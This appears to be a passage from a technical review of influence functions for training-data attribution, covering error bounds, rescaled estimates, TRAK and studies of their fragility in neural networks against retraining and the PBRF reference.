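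With n = 65,536, d = 512 and k = 1, that expression is 0.25. Removing one example causes a shift of order √d/n, or about 0.0003, so the bound on the error is hundreds of times larger than the effect being estimated. The bound also doesn't explain why Newton steps are more accurate than influence estimates, because the same kind of argument bounds the difference between the two estimates by a multiple of k²/(n²m²), which for small m is less than the bound on the Newton step's error.

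### Conditions near the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the conditions on every θ with conditions around the point where the Newton step ends. They require the remaining loss to have curvature of at least 1/C_op within a distance r of that end point. Between θ* and the end point, they require only that the change in the Hessian, multiplied by the step, give a vector no longer than a constant C_h. If C_h C_op < r, the remaining loss has a local minimum within C_h C_op of the end point. For a convex loss, this is also the global minimum, which is where retraining ends.

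The proof again starts from the leftover gradient, which now has length at most C_h. At a distance s from the end point in any direction, curvature has added at least s/C_op to the slope in that direction. When s is greater than C_h C_op, this increase exceeds the length of the leftover gradient, so the loss rises from there to the edge of the ball. The lowest point in the ball therefore lies within C_h C_op of the end point.

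All these quantities can be computed without retraining. In the one-parameter example with one zero removed, C_h is 0.0061 and, for r = 0.1, C_op is 0.456. The retrained parameter must therefore be within 0.0028 of the Newton step, and it is 0.0009 away. With all five zeros removed, no r satisfies the condition, because there is no minimum. The condition also fails with four removed, even though a minimum exists, so failing it is not evidence that the estimate is useless.

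To see how the errors scale, they apply the theorem to a logistic regression with independent standard normal inputs and best parameters whose length is of order 1. When k and d are both far below √n, they prove the following rates, up to constants and powers of log n.

| Removed examples | Newton step's error | Gap between Newton step and influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd/n² | (k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n² |
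| Worst case | (kd + k²)/n² | (k² + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n² |

These are lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so a tighter proof could not eliminate the gap. When the gap is much larger than the Newton step's error, it approximately equals the influence estimate's error.

For one random removal with d = 512, the Newton step's rate is 512/n² and the gap's rate is about 11,600/n², which is larger by a factor of √512, or about 23. The omitted constants and logarithms could change that factor considerably for a particular dataset, so the more reliable conclusion is that the Newton step's advantage grows like √d.

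The rates are easier to interpret when divided by the size of the parameter shift, which is about √(kd)/n when k random examples are removed. Relative to this shift, the Newton step's error is about √(kd)/n and the gap is about (k + d)/n, where d/n is the average leverage from least squares and k/n is the fraction of the data removed. When k and d are equal, the two relative errors are of the same order, so we can't tell from the rates which estimate is better.

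The condition on k and d is restrictive. For d = 512, n must be far above 512², or about 262,000. At n = 100 million, the influence estimate's relative error for a single removal would be around 5 in a million, so small that few people would compute a Newton step to reduce it. The Newton step's advantage matters in practice when d is a sizeable fraction of n, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not cover the datasets in the group experiments, because none has √n far above d.

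Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random removals continue to hold until k and d reach some constant fraction of n. Their simulation partly supports this. With n = 65,536 and d = 512, which is already twice √n, Newton steps were still substantially more accurate than influence estimates, especially for large groups. They found the same for a logistic regression trained on IMDB film reviews, using the outputs of BERT, a language model.

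### Rescaled influence functions

Rescaled influence functions divide each example's estimate by 1 − h and don't require a Newton step for every group. In logistic regression, h is q(1 − q)xᵀA⁻¹x, where A is the Hessian of the summed loss. The estimate for a group is then the sum of the Newton steps for removing each member alone, so one can still search for the most influential group by sorting the examples.

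Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five classification tasks covering images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Rescaled estimates generally agreed with both the Newton step and retraining, though they were less accurate on the sound recordings. Ordinary estimates were too small. In another test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set and estimated how removing the copy would change the prediction for the test image. The ordinary estimate again understated the effect.

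The rescaling also suggests why influence estimates often rank groups well but understate their effects. The datasets where this happens may consist mostly of examples with similar leverages. On images of cats and dogs, however, the ordinary estimates ranked the groups wrongly because the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the examples were selected, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate. A high rank correlation on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary estimates will rank groups well on another dataset whose examples differ more in leverage.

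Adding up the estimates for single removals still doesn't account for what the removed examples have in common. In the one-parameter example, removing four zeros gives a rescaled estimate of 0.889, only slightly better than the ordinary 0.8 and far from the actual 1.609. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore propose doubly rescaled influence functions, which also multiply the sum by n/(n − k). Removing a random group of k examples reduces the curvature by about k/n in every direction, so the inverse Hessian grows by a factor of about n/(n − k). Of the relative errors above, the first rescaling addresses d/n and the second addresses k/n.

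For random groups, the doubly rescaled estimate differs from the Newton step by at most about kd/n², the same order as the Newton step's own error. For worst-case groups, the singly rescaled estimate is within (kd + k²)/n² of the Newton step, and the second factor does not improve the rate. In the one-parameter example, the second factor raises the estimate from 0.889 to 1.481, but with only ten examples it can also make the estimate worse, as it does for a single zero, where it raises a nearly correct 0.222 to 0.247.

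### Exact answers to different questions

So far, the standard for judging influence estimates has been retraining without the example. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked how much the ranking of examples depends on that choice. They trained a logistic regression with a small penalty on 20,000 FashionMNIST clothing images. Because its loss has a single minimum, they could compute the effects of various changes and compare the resulting rankings with little approximation error.

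They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranking of training images by the effect of removing each one agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by the effect of adding a weight of 0.00001 to each one (τ = 0.980). At a weight of 0.1, τ fell to 0.771. Some disagreement is unsurprising at that weight, which is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of one image if the loss is an average over the 20,000 images.

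The choice of output mattered more. They took one gradient step on each training image and measured the change in either the loss on a test image or its logit, the raw score the model gives the correct class before scores are converted to probabilities. Ranking the training images by each measure gave a τ of 0.408, so the two rankings ordered about 30% of pairs differently. They can differ because a step on a training image can raise the correct class's score but raise another class's score more, which increases both the logit and the loss.

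The ranking after one gradient step barely agreed with the ranking from the inverse Hessian (τ = 0.043). Li and colleagues damped the inverse Hessian by 0.01, a hundred times the penalty in the model, which makes this comparison harder to interpret than the others. Even so, the result suggests that a one-step update is a poor test of an influence function, and an influence function a poor test of a one-step update. When they compared the undamped inverse-Hessian estimate with exact re-optimisation after the same upweighting, agreement declined as the weight grew and the minimum moved further away, as the theory for convex models predicts.

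Li and colleagues found that the choice of output, such as the loss or the logit, also affects practical results in neural networks. They trained an image classifier on data with 20% of the labels wrong and used influence scores to find the wrong labels. LiSSA had an average precision of 0.535 when examples were scored by their effect on the loss and 0.421 when they were scored by their effect on the logit. TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from several points in training, did better with the logit (0.602) than with the loss (0.349). A comparison that fixes the output in advance can therefore favour one method over the other.

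### Replacing a network with a logistic regression

*TRAK* applies the convex calculation to neural networks. It first replaces the network's output with a linear approximation around the trained parameters. For a two-class classifier, this gives a logistic regression in which the gradient of the output replaces the input x. A network may have millions of parameters, so the method then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Finally, it applies a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to these vectors.

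The full formula divides by 1 − h. The practical version omits this division and the weights q(1 − q), because doing so made little difference in experiments. It then averages over several trained models and sets small scores to zero. The paper applied the method to image classifiers, language models and models that link images with text, and it acknowledges that the results depend on how well the linear approximation fits.

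Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out the error from each step for models with fewer parameters than examples. They compared two extremes, a test example identical to a training example and a test example independent of all of them. The leave-one-out formula adds little error in either case. The linear approximation adds much more, and its error can be as large as the influence itself. One reason is that linearizing the outputs replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and the two can differ a lot when the model doesn't fit the data closely.

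The linear approximation still keeps large influences distinguishable from small ones, but the random projection can remove the difference. Projecting from d dimensions to s multiplies the influence of an identical example by about s/d and that of an independent one by about √(s/d), which shrinks it less. If s is too small, the large influences shrink to the size of the small ones. According to the theory, s must be much larger than d/‖θ‖² to prevent this, where θ is the true parameter vector of the data-generating process.

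A simulation with three classes and 200 parameters shows both effects. Each value in the table is the 5th percentile of influence for identical examples divided by the 95th percentile for independent ones, so a value below 1 means the two ranges overlap.

| Quantity | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Actual influence | 1.66 |
| After the linear approximation | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
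| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

The linear approximation overstated the influence of identical examples by roughly 60% to 80%, judging by the same percentiles, but barely reduced the separation. The separation disappeared below 100 dimensions. Tong and colleagues conclude that the method can find highly influential examples if the projection keeps enough dimensions, but that its exact ranking is unreliable.

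Telling an exact copy from an unrelated example is an easy test that a simple search for similar examples would also pass. Tong and colleagues' analysis of intermediate cases suggests that influence shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the two inputs, and that the errors shrink with it. Someone choosing among several similar training examples would then rely on the part of the ranking that the method gets wrong. The main theorems also assume that d is below n, which is rarely true of the networks *TRAK* was designed for. For larger models, Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis with a penalty on the parameters.

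## Small neural networks: early agreement and later failures

Training a neural network often stops before the loss reaches a minimum, at a point where the Hessian may have zero or negative eigenvalues. In 2017 Koh and Liang applied the formula at such a point anyway. They trained a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters over an image, on 10% of the MNIST digits. They limited it to 2,616 parameters because they would have to retrain it many times. After 500,000 steps its training loss was 0.14. The network had not converged by then, since another 500,000 steps, each using the whole training set, lowered the loss to 0.12.

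"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" added damping of λ = 0.01 because some eigenvalues of the network's Hessian were not positive. For one misclassified test image, it removed each of the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence in turn and continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

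They also explained why the formula might work before convergence. If the average gradient g is not zero, removing example k and taking a damped Newton step moves the parameters by about

−(H + λI)⁻¹g + ε(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ_k.

The first term comes from further training and is the same for every k, so it shifts every measured difference by roughly the same amount and doesn't affect a correlation. But the derivation drops a smaller term that does depend on k. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) keeps this term. Its formula replaces ∇ℓ_k with ∇ℓ_k + ∇²ℓ_kΔ, where Δ is the step that further training on all the data would take. This is approximately the gradient of example k at the parameters that further training would reach, so the simpler formula is accurate only if the model is already close to them.

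The correlation of 0.86 covers less than 2% of the training images. These have the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise. The test therefore excludes any image with a large actual effect but a small predicted one. The retraining was also only 6% as long as the original run, so the model could stay near the original solution even if training from scratch would have led to a different one.

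### Near-zero and negative eigenvalues

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the damped estimate multiplies the gradient by ε/(h + λ). The table gives 1/(h + λ) for some example eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue h | No damping | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 |
| −0.009 | −111 | −125 | 1,000 |
| −0.02 | −50 | −53 | −100 |

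Damping barely affects the steep direction, but it almost entirely determines the multiplier in the nearly flat one (h = 0.0001). Negative eigenvalues cause worse problems. At h = −0.009, damping of 0.01 nearly cancels the eigenvalue and produces a huge multiplier, while damping of 0.001 gives a multiplier of the opposite sign. When the multiplier is negative, the predicted shift lowers the loss on the removed example, although removing it should raise that loss. The Gauss–Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but many of its eigenvalues are still near zero.

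The algorithms that avoid inverting H directly also have problems. Conjugate gradients, the method Koh and Liang used for their network, computes (H + λI)⁻¹v by minimising ½tᵀ(H + λI)t − vᵀt over t. If any eigenvalue of H + λI is negative, this expression has no minimum, and LiSSA diverges. LiSSA also converges very slowly when an eigenvalue is positive but small, and a larger step size can't compensate if another eigenvalue is large.

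LiSSA is also noisy, because it uses random batches. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) found that LiSSA converges only if the batches are large enough, though this requirement was mild for the models they considered. They choose the batch size, scaling and number of steps from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues).

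### Deeper and wider networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether Koh and Liang's result extended to other networks. They began with the Iris dataset, measurements of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed one flower and trained for another 7,500 steps from those parameters. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the predicted and actual effects of removing each of the top 16.6% of training flowers.

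For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so damping of 0.001 was added. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA's stochastic estimate lowered the correlation only slightly, though by more in deeper networks.

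Basu and colleagues partly attributed the decline to curvature, because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth. In one of the deeper networks, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But a linearisation becomes inaccurate when curvature changes over the distance the parameters move, not merely when it is high, and the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure that change. Raising the weight decay also makes the Hessian easier to invert and brings different retraining runs closer together, either of which could also have raised the correlation.

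They then repeated the experiment on 10% of MNIST with a convolutional network of about 2,600 parameters. With weight decay, they reproduced Koh and Liang's result for the 100 most influential training images. The estimates agreed well with retraining for some test images, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Agreement was much worse for 100 training images around the 30th percentile of influence. Without weight decay, it was poor for both groups.

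For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used the 40 most influential training images and retrained for 6% of the original steps. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs. The VGG and ResNet networks are much deeper than the first two networks.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
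|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network clearly did better than the deep ones on MNIST. Differences among the deep networks are harder to interpret because, with 40 pairs, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.26 runs from about −0.06 to 0.53. Weight decay did not always help, as three of the networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

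The correlations were lower still on harder datasets. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the estimates over eight test images had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.78 for the small network on MNIST. The ImageNet test, with 1.2 million training photographs, used two test images and the 50 most influential training images for each, and every correlation was below 0.15.

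### Scores that change from run to run

Whereas Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining, K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether each method gave the same scores when they changed a detail of training that should not matter. They trained small convolutional networks with weight decay to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. They varied the initialisation, the order of the data or the batch size, and kept everything else fixed. For each test image, they compared the influence scores of all the training images between pairs of networks.

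| What changed | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Order of the data | 0.112 | 0.071 |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.011 |

These average Pearson correlations are all close to zero. After a change of initialisation, only 19% of the training images in the top tenth by leave-one-out score stayed there, where chance would give 10%. The correlations were even lower on handwritten letters. The influence scores used the exact inverse of the damped Hessian, so the instability didn't come from an approximate solver. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in damping changed these scores a lot.

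They concluded that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks, and proposed averaging scores over many models. When leave-one-out scores on MNIST were averaged over 20 models, the averages from two separate sets of models had a Pearson correlation of 0.595, up from 0.238 for single models. The correlation for influence functions stayed near zero (0.005). A near-singular Hessian could explain this, because it would give a few models enormous scores that dominate each average.

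However, an influence function whose scores change with the seed may still predict retraining, because the results of retraining from the same initialisation could change in the same way. Basu and colleagues found that the agreement between estimates and retraining varied little across initialisations for two small MNIST networks. The two studies also tested different images. K and Søgaard computed correlations over all the images instead of only the most influential ones. Their networks were at least 95% accurate, so removing a training image probably changed very little in most cases. Instability in the ranking of hundreds of such images matters less than instability among the top ten.

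### Whether the tests caused the failures

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure may have caused the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found that neither depth nor width significantly affected the correlation. The largest eigenvalue still rose with both, which is further evidence that it does not explain the failures. They attributed the difference from the earlier results to their repetitions and statistical tests.

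The repetitions are an improvement, but the two experiments also differ because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its parameters. With the earlier layers frozen, training the last layer is logistic regression on fixed inputs, so the loss is convex. In their depth experiment, the last layer had 15 weights however many layers came before it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether depth makes influence estimates worse when all the layers can change.

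They also objected to Spearman correlation. Two of their examples had a correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates closely matched retraining apart from their scale in one and differed substantially in the other. This is a good reason to plot the individual effects. But it doesn't explain the failures of the larger networks, where the correlations were low.

Their criticism of warm-start retraining is more convincing. During retraining, the test loss changed smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. They also pointed out that removing one example has a smaller effect when the dataset is larger. It changes the weights by 1/150 on Iris but by 1/60,000 on MNIST, so the same amount of retraining noise matters much more on MNIST.

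Basu and colleagues had already seen this problem on ImageNet. When they trained the original network for two more passes over all the training data, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. A change that was the same in every retraining run would not affect the correlation, but they also found that the measured effects varied widely between runs. They suggested removing groups of images to get a larger effect. Their preliminary group tests on ResNet18 still gave correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST, although removing a group also makes the linearisation less accurate.

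Influence functions also failed in Epifano and colleagues' experiments on larger networks. On MNIST, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They acknowledged that they could not say exactly where or why the validation procedures fail. Their work shows that a low correlation is weak evidence against influence functions when retraining is noisy, but it does not show that the estimates were accurate.

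### Telling the causes apart

A low correlation can come from inverting an almost singular Hessian, from an inaccurate linearisation or from a poor retraining reference. Checking the inversion requires no retraining. If using a slightly different damping term λ or running the solver longer changes the ranking, the estimate is numerically unreliable. An exact inverse removes solver error but not sensitivity to damping, as K and Søgaard's results show.

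The linearisation is inaccurate if the formula gives the correct slope at ε = 0 but the response curves before ε reaches 1/n. To test for this, one can reduce an example's weight by a tenth of 1/n, retrain, and multiply the change by ten. If the result is closer to the prediction than full removal was, linearisation error explains at least part of the discrepancy. The smaller change is harder to distinguish from noise, so the test works best when retraining is repeatable. Basu and colleagues instead compared the predicted and actual sizes of the parameter shifts on Iris, and described the difference as error in the Taylor expansion. That difference could also include the effects of damping and further training.

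To control for data order and the effect of further training, Wei and colleagues (2024) continued training with and without an example, subtracted the first result from the second, and averaged the difference over random data orders. Across tabular, image and text models, influence functions approximated this reference fairly steadily as further training went on, but never as well as simple gradient comparisons did at their best. A cleaner warm-start reference therefore did not by itself produce close agreement. Bae and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that influence estimates for several such networks closely matched the PBRF even where they matched neither warm-start nor cold-start retraining, so most of the mismatch came from the choice of reference rather than the linearisation or the solver.

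## Splitting the mismatch with retraining into five parts

The damped influence formula differs from cold-start retraining in several ways. It starts from the trained parameters instead of the initial ones, adds a penalty for moving away from that starting point, and replaces the actual training loss with a quadratic approximation. For each example they removed, Bae and colleagues computed six sets of parameters, changing one feature between each set and the next, and measured how far apart neighbouring sets were.

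In the table, θ₀ denotes the initial parameters, θ_s denotes the parameters at the end of the original run, whether or not it converged, and δ = θ − θ_s. D_i, defined below, penalizes changes to the model's output for example i, and G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian at θ_s.

| Result | Objective | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | L − εℓ_k | θ₀ | – |
| Warm start | L − εℓ_k | θ_s | Warm-start gap |
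| Proximal warm start | L − εℓ_k + (λ/2)‖δ‖² | θ_s | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | (1/n) Σ D_i − εℓ_k + (λ/2)‖δ‖² | θ_s | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | ½δᵀGδ − ε∇ℓ_kᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖² | θ_s | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | LiSSA's approximate solution of the row above | θ_s | Solver error |

The warm-start gap can arise when the loss has many minima, as in the three-parameter regression. Damping causes the proximity gap. The non-convergence gap arises because most training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then continues without example k, the model changes mainly because of the extra training and only slightly because the example is missing.

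Bae and colleagues use "gap" for a difference between correct answers to two different questions, and "error" for the inaccuracy that the linearisation and the solver introduce into the answer to a single question.

### A loss that the trained model already minimises

To remove the effect of further training, they replaced the training loss with one that θ_s already minimises. It penalises each output for moving away from the trained model's output, and it measures the movement with a Bregman divergence, the height of a convex function above its tangent. If v is the trained model's output on example i, u is a new output and ℓ_i is the loss as a function of the output, the divergence is

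D_i(u, v) = ℓ_i(u) − ℓ_i(v) − ℓ_i′(v)(u − v).

With squared error, ½(u − y)², a label y = 10 and a trained output of 7 give a loss of 4.5. Moving the output to 8 lowers the loss to 2. The tangent to the loss at 7 has a slope of −3, so the tangent's value at 8 is 1.5, and the divergence is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Moving the output to 6 instead also gives 0.5, although 6 is further from the label. In general, the divergence is ½(u − v)², where u is the new output and v is the old one, so it is the squared error with the old output in place of the label. For cross-entropy, the divergence is likewise the loss with the old predicted probabilities as labels, apart from a constant.

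The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D_i(f_i(θ), f_i(θ_s)) − εℓ_k(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²,

where f_i(θ) is the output on example i. The divergence term holds the predictions in place, the middle term pushes the loss on example k up, and the last term holds the parameters in place. At ε = 0 there is no push. Both penalties are then zero at θ_s and positive or zero everywhere else, so θ_s is the minimum even if the training loss still had a slope there. This requires the loss to be convex in the output, which squared error and cross-entropy are, but it does not require convexity in the parameters.

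At ε = 1/n, the value that corresponds to removing one example, the terms for example k partly cancel. The remainder, D_k/n − ℓ_k/n, is linear in the model's output on example k, so it pushes that output with constant strength in the direction that raises the loss. The PBRF for a removal therefore describes a model that roughly keeps its predictions on the other examples while fitting example k less well.

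The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose λ = 0 and training stopped at θ = 3 instead of reaching the mean, 4. The table gives the shift in θ from 3 after removing one number.

| Number removed | Warm start | Warm start minus further training on all five | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1.4 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
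| 1 | +1.75 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Removing the 4 leaves the mean unchanged, but a warm start without it still raises θ by 1, as further training on all five numbers would. The PBRF excludes that rise. But it depends on the gradients at θ = 3, where the model is still below the 4, so it gives a small negative effect for removing the 4, even though removal makes no difference at convergence. The PBRF therefore doesn't predict what example k would contribute after further training.

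Linearising the PBRF gives the influence formula. For a small δ, the output on example i changes by about J_iδ, where J_i is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the parameters. The divergence and its slope are both zero at θ_s, so the leading term is quadratic, and its average over the examples is ½δᵀGδ. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, show that G is the exact curvature of the divergence term at θ_s. The part of a Hessian that the Gauss–Newton version leaves out is multiplied here by the change in the loss's slope since θ_s, which is zero at θ_s itself. Replacing ℓ_k with its tangent then gives

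½δᵀGδ − ε∇ℓ_kᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖².

The gradient of this is zero when (G + λI)δ = ε∇ℓ_k, so δ = ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ_k. This is the damped influence formula, and no step in deriving it requires that training has converged or that the Hessian of the training loss is positive.

### Twenty removals per setting

Bae and colleagues applied the decomposition to logistic regressions on two medical datasets and to fully connected networks with two hidden layers, trained on two small regression datasets and on 10% of MNIST and FashionMNIST. They also applied it to an eight-layer autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images of digits, four convolutional networks, and a two-layer transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank text collection.

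In each setting, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The original run took K passes over the data. The cold start took 1.5K passes, using the original batch order for the first K. The runs from θ_s took 0.5K passes, so the warm and cold starts both totaled 1.5K passes. They measured each gap or error as the average distance between the two networks' outputs over the training set.

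| Model | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
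| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Different models' outputs have different scales, so the values are mainly useful for comparisons within a row. For logistic regression, all five parts round to zero, as the theory for strongly convex losses predicts. In the neural networks, the gaps are mostly far larger than the errors, although AlexNet's proximity gap is smaller than its solver error.

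These distances add up to an upper limit on the distance between the cold start and the influence estimate. They are not shares of the total mismatch, because steps in opposite directions can cancel. The non-convergence gap may also include an effect of step size, because for most of the networks the PBRF runs used a tenth of the original learning rate, and the paper mentions no such reduction for the retraining runs.

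A linearisation error of 0.000 is also less impressive than it looks, because removing one example among thousands barely moves the PBRF, and any reasonable approximation will end up near it. The error needs to be small compared with the effect of the removal, which correlations test better. The next table compares predicted changes in test loss on MNIST with the changes under each reference.

| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold start | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
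|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

LeNet's two errors round to 0.000 and 0.001, yet the Spearman correlation between its influence estimates and the PBRF is only 0.52. The Pearson correlation of 0.93 probably reflects a few examples with large effects, while the estimates ranked the rest poorly.

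With 20 pairs, the 95% interval is about −0.25 to 0.60 for the perceptron's correlation of 0.22, and 0.57 to 0.92 for ResNet-20's 0.81. The contrast between the PBRF and retraining is too large to be due to chance in sampling. Most differences between networks could be due to chance, and so could the negative cold-start correlation, which suggests that influence estimates are worse than useless for a cold start. For what appears to be the same perceptron, the paper's appendix gives a cold-start Pearson correlation of −0.10 instead of −0.55, with the same Spearman correlation of 0.01. The perceptron's warm-start gap also varied between removals, with a mean of 0.208 and a spread of 0.732. One or two unusual removals could account for most of that gap and for the negative correlation.

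The paper reports no correlations for the transformer, which had the largest linearisation and solver errors. It therefore provides the least evidence about the kind of network that language models use.

### A check with the real training loss

Some of the improvement may depend on the PBRF's change to the training objective. Bae and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the real loss. They continued training from θ_s once with all the data and once without example k, then added the difference between the two sets of final parameters to θ_s. They computed the influence estimates for this test with the ordinary Hessian. The table gives the Pearson correlations between these estimates and each reference for the perceptrons.

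| Dataset | Warm start | Difference between two continued runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The subtraction is between parameters, so it brings the model back near θ_s, where the influence formula takes the test gradient, before the test loss is measured. A test example's gradient can change a lot during further training, which would explain why the subtraction helps. Subtracting the change in test loss instead would leave the correlations as they were if further training changed the loss by the same amount whichever example was missing.

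This is better evidence for influence functions than the match with the PBRF, because it uses the network's original training loss, with no penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. But it only covers perceptrons. Wei and colleagues averaged a similar comparison over 100 data orders and found much lower agreement for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews than for networks on tabular data.

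### What makes each part larger or smaller

Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on the MNIST perceptron. Widening the hidden layers from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearisation error, as expected if wide networks train more linearly. They found no strong relation with depth between 1 and 15 layers, whereas Basu and colleagues had found that deeper networks did worse. Longer training, up to 9,000 passes, reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch, because it adds curvature to the training loss, making the loss behave more like a strongly convex one.

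A larger λ reduced the solver error. It also reduced the linearisation error by keeping the parameters close to θ_s, but it widened the proximity gap. Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap, so the close match for single examples may not hold for large groups.

Choi and colleagues tested groups with a larger sample. They removed 100 random groups from each of three models and compared the predicted effects with the PBRF on 100 test examples. The ordinary estimates ranked the groups accurately, so the accurate ranking seen with 20 removals was evidently not due to chance, at least for models of this size. The sizes of the estimates could still be improved. Multiplying each group's estimate by a factor that accounts for the removed examples' curvature raised R², which also penalises errors of scale, on all three models. With this correction,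 the median R² was 0.965 for a ResNet9 with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed and 0.891 for a logistic regression with 30% of its images of dogs and fish removed. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling their contributions separately raised these values to 0.975 and 0.945.

### Does a different target rescue the method?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually assume, and are not inherently fragile. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) accepts this. Wei and colleagues object that the Bregman objective is non-standard and tailored to be closer to influence functions. They consider further training a more generic test.

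The agreement between influence estimates and the PBRF is partly built in, because the influence formula is the PBRF's linearisation. But that guarantees agreement only when ε is small enough. Whether 1/n is small enough in a real network has to be tested, and for the small networks in these tests it mostly is small enough.

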